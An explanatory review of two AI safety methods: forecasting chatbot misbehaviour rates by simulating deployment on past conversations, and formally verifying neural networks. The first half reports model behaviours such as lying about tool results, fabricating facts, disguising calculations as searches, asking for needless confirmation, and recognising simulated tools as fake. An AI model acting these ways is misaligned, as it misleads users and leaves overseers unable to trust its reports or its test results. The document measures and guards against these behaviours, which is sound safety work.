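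The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from conversations with GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they reconstructed forecasts after the fact, using conversations with each model's predecessor. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

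They preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4:

- The simulation would forecast rates more accurately than the assumption that nothing changes from GPT-5.2.
- It would also forecast them more accurately than OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a standard test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. This comparison covered nine categories of disallowed content.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

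For the first two, they scored each forecast p against the number of flagged replies K among N real ones:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

The score is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. It gives common behaviours more weight, because the same percentage error in their rates involves more replies.

The results did not support the first hypothesis. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where p is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the two forecasts were equally good). The table gives some of the forecasts in cases per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.2 rate is also the no-change forecast.

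| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would become about three times as common, which the no-change forecast could not do. Its errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed this success.

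On the second hypothesis, the simulation scored better than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories, with p = 0.047. The researchers calculated the p-value by swapping the two forecasts' scores in every possible combination of the nine categories. Of the 512 combinations, 24 gave the simulation an average advantage at least as large as the observed one.

The challenging prompts were a weak comparison, however. To convert the results on those prompts into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to only three earlier models. For non-violent crime, the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the true rate was 11.4. Judging by the reported rates, the no-change forecast was closer than the forecast from the challenging prompts in five of the nine categories.

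The evidence is consistent with the third hypothesis. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. In a sample of that size, a behaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times on average, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5%. But the researchers had to assume that the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times. And because the audit found nothing new, the researchers could not use GPT-5.4 to test whether simulation can reveal new misbehaviour before release.

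### Predicting the direction of change

Before a release, a developer may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues looked at disallowed-content categories whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts.

These cases come from three releases, and only four involve GPT-5.4. The simulation gave the correct result for all four, and the challenging prompts did for two. The other nine cases are reconstructions. Three of the six misses from the challenging prompts were ties in the extremism category. No model had failed any of the prompts in that category, so the test could not show a change in either direction.

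A forecaster also can't know in advance which rates will change by a factor of at least 1.5. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, predictions from the simulation were right eight times and those from the challenging prompts nine times. Selecting large changes favours the simulation even more when it is compared with a forecast of no change, which is bound to do badly on them. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

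OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all three releases. It also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets those differences roughly right will correlate strongly with the observed rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of roughly 0.87 for both the simulation and the no-change forecast.

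### The calculator-hacking error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who relied on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

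To find the source of such errors, the researchers ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations that users had really had with GPT-5.4. If $r_{5.2}$ is the simulated rate on the old conversations and $r_{5.4}$ the simulated rate on the new ones, then

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{observed}} = \frac{r_{5.2}}{r_{5.4}} \times \frac{r_{5.4}}{\text{observed}}$$

The first factor is the error from using old conversations. The second is the error from the simulated environment, which can differ from the real product in how the model generates text or in what its tools return. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

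The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product. They have since corrected this. If they are right, later forecasts should be better, but the study doesn't test this on a new release.

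Errors from using old conversations may be harder to remove, because people change what they ask. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from updates OpenAI made to the models' instructions during those weeks. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period but now think the most recent ones would have worked better.

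### How far ahead the forecasts were

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026 and say this was before GPT-5.4's release. But their measurement period, 12 to 26 March, was supposed to begin seven days after release, which would put the release on 5 March. Time zones may explain the difference. Either way, the researchers registered these forecasts six days before the first conversation that could be used to test them.

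After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team then found and corrected two mistakes in the rival forecasts. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation.

| Forecasts | Better than no change | Better than challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
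| Registered 20 April, with outcomes still hidden | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections, with outcomes known | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Only the March forecasts could have informed a decision about the release, and they did not clearly beat either rival. The April forecasts still count as predictions in the most important sense, because the team fixed them before seeing the results. But people had been using GPT-5.4 for six weeks by then, so what the team had heard about the model could have influenced the April changes. Williams and colleagues say the final p = 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. In its summary for general readers, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered but does not mention the April update.

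The claim that simulation can discover new misbehaviour also rests on reconstruction. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and it was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations from the period. When they later simulated GPT-5.1's deployment with conversations from GPT-5, their automated audit found it. The new model produced the behaviour in its own replies, so the older conversations did not need to contain it. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, and the researchers already knew there was something to find.

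### Agents and their tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the files and websites it used may have changed since then. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm that the simulation is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used its coding agent, Codex. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls, and read-only versions of network services. A third model then compared real and simulated sessions and tried to pick out the real one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had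 all of them. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

Realistic sessions don't guarantee accurate forecasts. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, which suggests that the environment caused little error. They also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 but did not report how the forecasts compared with the model's behaviour after release.

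Newer models may be better at recognizing simulated tools. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report from the UK's AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through simulated cybersecurity tasks. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated. The rate was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models, including GPT-5.5. AISI's simulator was different from OpenAI's, which may be more convincing. But if a model behaves differently when its reasoning treats the tools as fake, the simulation could overestimate or underestimate its failure rate in deployment.

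### Forecasts from public conversations

Only the developer has recent private conversations. To test whether outsiders could use the method, the researchers repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

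Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models and 19 categories in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the real one, although those conversations predate the behaviour by more than a year.

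A model's private reasoning helps graders recognize dishonesty, but outside auditors usually can't see it. Without it, the average forecasting error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though forecasts of concealed uncertainty became much worse.

WildChat was least useful for behaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in its short conversations. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 across the eight misalignment categories, which include all six. A few extreme misses may have inflated the larger figure. The test also covered only OpenAI's models, and WildChat may suit them unusually well because its conversations were with their predecessors.

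### Rare and severe failures

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest adding a form of importance sampling for such rare behaviours.

A larger sample would not help predict a failure that depends on something new. When a developer gives a model a new tool, earlier conversations contain no requests that use it. More capable models also attract users with different and more ambitious tasks. The study excluded business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so its results may not apply to these uses either.

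The forecasts also don't measure severity. A grader counts a mildly hostile reply and a dangerous threat each as one case of harassment, so the severe cases could become more common while the total falls. OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke the worst failures.

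## Proving that a region contains no failures

A simulated deployment can easily miss a failure that occurs once in a billion replies. Formal verification can rule out such a failure because it covers every input in a region at once instead of running the model on a sample.

If the region is small and finite, an engineer can test every input in it. There are a million sums of two whole numbers below 1,000, so running the carry adder on all of them would prove that it makes no mistakes in that region. But many networks take inputs that vary continuously, such as distances or pixel brightness, so no list of tests can cover them all.

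### Three possible results

A verification problem consists of a network f, an input region X and a property P that the output should have. A verifier is a program that tries to decide whether

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad P(f(x)) \text{ holds}$$

For example, X might contain every image that differs from a photograph of a stop sign by at most ε in the brightness of each pixel, and P might be that the network outputs "stop sign".

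The verifier may prove the property, find a counterexample (an input in the region that violates the property), or leave the question undecided. An undecided result means that the verifier ran out of time or that its method was too imprecise, so it is not evidence of a failure.

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) turns such a question into a search for one number. Its networks judge whether a power grid is in a safe state by scoring "safe" and "unsafe" separately. The method searches for the smallest value of the safe score minus the unsafe score anywhere in the region. If that minimum is above zero, the network answers "safe" for every input in the region.

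### Bounding the output

Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which compute ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A unit is inactive when its input is negative and active when it is positive. If every unit stayed either active or inactive throughout the region, the network would reduce to a linear formula there, which is easy to bound. But a unit can switch between active and inactive within the region.

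A simple example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The two units cancel, so y is always 0. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 0.1.

The fastest method, interval bounds, calculates a range for each unit separately. Each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct but too wide to be useful, because it allows for one unit outputting 1 while the other outputs 0, which can't happen when both receive the same x.

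Linear relaxation keeps some of the connection to x by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the unit's input ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

$$\alpha x \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{u(x-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Here the upper line is (x + 1)/2. Using the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α = 0, the right side can reach 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = ½, the x terms cancel and y is at most ½. This is still more than 0.1, so the property remains undecided. Because the bound depends on the slope α, the best tools search for good slopes automatically.

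Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. If x is positive, both units give x, so y = x − x = 0. If x is negative, both give 0, so y = 0. This proves the property, but only because the verifier kept x as a symbol. If it had used intervals after the split, each unit in the positive half would still range from 0 to 1, and the bounds on y would be −1 and 1.

| Method | Proved range of y |
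|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −1 to 1 |
| Linear relaxation with the best slopes | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Split at zero, then interval bounds | −1 to 1 |
| Split at zero, keeping x as a symbol | exactly 0 |

A verifier could also cut the positive half into ten pieces of width 0.1. Interval bounds would then keep y within 0.1 of zero on each piece, which is just enough. But ten pieces along each of five inputs make 100,000 boxes, and a small colour image has 3,072 inputs. Verifiers of image networks therefore usually split on whether units are active. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis write this choice as a variable r that is either 0 or 1. If a unit has input $\hat z$, output z, and known limits $\hat z^{\min}$ and $\hat z^{\max}$ on its input, the constraints are

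$$z \ge \hat z,\qquad z \ge 0,\qquad z \le \hat z - \hat z^{\min}(1-r),\qquad z \le \hat z^{\max}\, r$$

Setting r to 1 forces z to equal $\hat z$, and setting r to 0 forces z to be 0. With n undecided units, there are up to $2^n$ cases. Branch and bound is practical because the bounds often prove the property for a whole group of cases, so the verifier doesn't have to check each one separately.

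### Collision avoidance for drones

The best-known early test involved ACAS Xu, a system in development that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Its original version looked up advice in a table larger than two gigabytes, which might not fit on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers had trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and together they took up less than three megabytes. Each network receives five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

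*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are about $10^{90}$ combinations of active and inactive units to check by brute force. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities, to search for an input that breaks the property. During the search it lets ReLUs take inconsistent values and corrects them one at a time. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after correcting it five times. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

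Reluplex proved, for example, that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. But for one property it ran out of time on four of 45 networks, and for another it gave no answer.

Property 8 applies when the aircraft are far apart vertically and the previous advice was a weak left turn. The network should then advise either "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input that violated this property and for which the network's advice differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining.

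Reluplex also found that 35 networks broke property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the mistake was in the property.

### What current tools can handle

An annual competition compares verifiers on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

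Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, and α,β-CROWN took less than three seconds for most of them. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
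| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, but α,β-CROWN settled every verification problem for it. The vision transformer problems are difficult partly because these networks contain more kinds of nonlinear calculation than a simple ReLU network, and because the easy problems had been removed.

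The size of the region matters at least as much. The proofs for indoor object recognition cover camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The verification questions about vision transformers allow each pixel to change by one step out of 255. A developer could therefore have a proof for every photograph in a test set and still not know whether the model would fail on a photograph taken from across the room.

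Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to lower accuracy. One network in the competition, trained to withstand changes of up to eight brightness steps per pixel, classified 57.2% of ordinary test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35.5% of the test images that no change within the limit would alter the correct answer. Across six such networks, about 5% of 60,000 questions remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

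A verifier is a program and can contain mistakes. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. ACT may be right, but the organizers counted ten of its answers in other parts of the competition as wrong. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the vision transformer problems exclude cases where a standard attack had found one. These problems are therefore a weak test of whether a tool's proofs are sound. Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

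### Mapping and measuring a failure region

A verifier that stops at one counterexample doesn't show how much of the region fails. Preimage approximation estimates which inputs fail. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that produce any of them, so the failing inputs are the preimage of the outputs that break the property.

The straight lines used in linear relaxation can bound this region from inside and outside. Suppose x again lies between −1 and 1, and a network fails when ReLU(x) is above 0.6. The true failure region is x > 0.6. The lower line, x, is above 0.6 throughout that region, so every input there certainly fails. The upper line, (x + 1)/2, is at most 0.6 when x is at most 0.2, so those inputs are certainly safe. Inputs between 0.2 and 0.6 remain unresolved. Splitting at zero resolves them, because both lines then match the ReLU exactly on each side.

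Such a map supports proven forecasts of where the model will fail, and it bounds the size of the failure region. Before the split, failures must fill between 20% and 40% of the range, and after it, exactly 20%. Measuring the region exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether it is empty, so for larger networks researchers often estimate its size by sampling, which gives a statistical result. The failure rate in use also depends on how often each input comes up, so even an exact size is not enough to determine it.

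Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis calculate the largest region around a given power grid state in which the neural network's answer stays the same. The answer may change at the edge of this region because the grid really becomes unsafe there. To tell whether the change is a failure, they have to work out the correct answer at the edge separately.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can sometimes give a guarantee for networks too large for these methods, and it needs only the network's answers. The user adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and uses the most common answer in place of the network's answer to the original image.

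A small change to the original image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning answer, the vote provably stays the same for every change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and R is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels.

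The formula is a theorem, but the user has to estimate p from a sample, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, 0.1% in the examples here. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the user can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius grows only to 1.9.

The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network. The vote can also be stable but wrong. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the copies harder to recognize, so the vote may become less accurate.

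### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

The verifiers in the competition mostly treat a network as a large set of equations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues asked whether knowing how a network works could make a proof shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

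They found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies the numbers it attends to into the answer. They then used this explanation to prove lower bounds on the model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
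| Use the network's structure and check simplified inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof uses the fact that if one of these networks is right on certain related inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original input. The shortest proof replaces parts of the calculation with simple approximations, so it doesn't have to check all of those related inputs. Wherever the explanation is incomplete, a proof has to assume the worst about what is missing.

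Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. The middle proof allows for a failure rate of 4.7%, almost 60 times the true average, and the shortest allows for almost 30%. These percentages are guaranteed limits on how often a network fails when all inputs are equally likely, but they don't show which inputs fail.

Part of the loss arises because a proof that bounds two terms of a network's calculation separately may assume a different input for each, as in y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the shared part from one term to the other before bounding them. Without this step, the shortest proof guaranteed only 34.9% accuracy instead of 70.2%.

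They also found that bounds were tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should give a short proof and a tight bound. It cites two later studies that use the method, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Wu and colleagues applied it to networks that learn group operations from abstract algebra, and obtained useful bounds with their own explanation but not with earlier ones alone.

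The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is that small unexplained errors compound. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. They suggest that one option is to replace worst-case proofs with arguments about typical cases, which is close to the Alignment Research Center's current approach.

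### What has been certified for language models

Useful regions are harder to describe for language models than for image networks, because changing one word can completely change a prompt's meaning. A language model's answers are also usually random. Most certificates from 2025 and 2026 therefore cover something narrower than a failure-free set of prompts, and many combine a proof with sampling.

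*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) proves a limit that holds for every possible prompt. It considers systems meant to stay on one subject, such as a tax adviser that should not discuss chemistry, and compares the language model with a generator of text on the permitted subject. Suppose the generator ignores the user's prompt, and the system blocks any response that the language model makes more than 1,000 times as probable as the generator does. If the generator gives a particular chemistry answer a probability of $10^{-20}$, no prompt can raise the system's probability of giving that answer above $10^{-17}$. This limit applies to one exact response, and the same information could appear in many wordings. To make a claim about a whole forbidden subject, the paper uses a finite collection of unwanted responses, so that claim depends on how well the collection represents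 other unwanted responses.

Other methods prove bounds for one prompt at a time. A language model gives every possible answer a definite probability, so a verifier can bound the chance of a safe answer without examining every answer. If the safe answers it has examined have a total probability of 60% and the unsafe ones 5%, the chance of a safe answer must be between 60% and 95%. *BEAVER* (2025) proves such bounds for randomly drawn prompts. It reports with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in a privacy test were risky for each of five models. Although the bound for each sampled prompt is proved, the 42% figure is a statistical inference, and it shows that failures are present without proving that any region is free of them.

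Such bounds can be too wide to help. *Lumos* (2025) certifies bounds on the chance of a safe answer when prompts come with randomly sampled jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around safety training. For one prompt to Llama-3.2-3B, the certified range was 4% to 95%. For the median prompt, it was 57% to 100%.

Some certificates are entirely statistical. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the chance that a given prompt leads to a harmful output, using exact confidence limits. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error rate of language models that judge whether other models' answers are safe. This bound holds with a chosen probability, as long as the model, its settings, its standing instructions and the mix of prompts stay the same after certification. A developer who updates the model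 or attracts different users would need a new certificate.

Researchers have also tried to certify mechanisms inside language models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined two attention heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had found to detect repeated names. They tried to prove that each head would still give the most attention to the same word if the numbers representing the words changed slightly. For changes of up to 0.0005, they succeeded on all 60 test sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other, although both heads belong to the circuit Wang and colleagues published. Even changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so these regions contain no sentence other than the original.

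The certificates for this first layer are proved. For deeper layers and the whole network, Zhang and colleagues estimate an error term from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 test cases, which supports these certificates but does not prove them. They also derive a fully proved error term, but in a small test network it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled one.

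*BlockCert* (2025) also combines proof with measurement. It replaces parts of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, with simpler versions and calculates an upper limit on the total error this can cause. The proof checker Lean verified the theorem used to add up the errors, but the errors themselves are measured on sample inputs. The paper also assumes, without proof, a limit on how much each part of the model can amplify an error. It states that it does not guarantee the total error limit for all possible inputs.

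### What a proof takes for granted

A proof covers every input in its region, so it needs no held-out failures. It can still mislead if one of its premises is wrong. For example, the region may be badly chosen, or the standard may be, as with ACAS Xu's property 2.

For example, the developers of the competition's sentence classifiers reworded each sentence in many ways, converted the versions into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it. A counterexample may also match no real sentence. And the proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that converts sentences into numbers.

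Proofs from many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and the result can depend on the order in which they add numbers. A network that passes by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic could therefore fail on a real machine. Katz and colleagues checked for rounding errors as Reluplex ran but did not guarantee that these errors would not affect its answers.

Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the limits, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. The 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to lie exactly within the region. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that very close cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

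### Can guarantees extend to the real world?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for proofs about how AI systems affect the world, not just about their outputs, and proposes three components for producing them. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

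Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification can't provide strong guarantees against the threats that cause the most concern. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only as far as the model of the world is accurate. Nobody can model in enough detail, for example, how a new molecule would affect a human body. Even a perfect model would require measurements of the starting conditions that people have no way to collect.

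Supporters can answer that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it is cautious enough. A model that allows the other aircraft to make any turn it physically can would cover anything a real pilot might do. A guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and a monitor can switch to a simpler backup system if events contradict the model. These answers are convincing for machines with well-understood physics but much weaker for biology or human persuasion, where a model cautious enough to be right might rule out almost every useful action.

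Even for ACAS Xu, where the movements of two aircraft are comparatively easy to model, Reluplex proved only properties of the networks' advice, not that aircraft following it would avoid collisions. Katz and colleagues suggest proving collision avoidance by combining their method with separate research on safe flight regions.

AI is making proofs easier to obtain. Two researchers used the coding assistant Claude Code to build vibecheck in two months, and the tool came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organizers recorded no wrong answers. But a better verifier can't detect that a specification leaves out an important harm or that a world model is false, so finding those errors still takes observation and testing.
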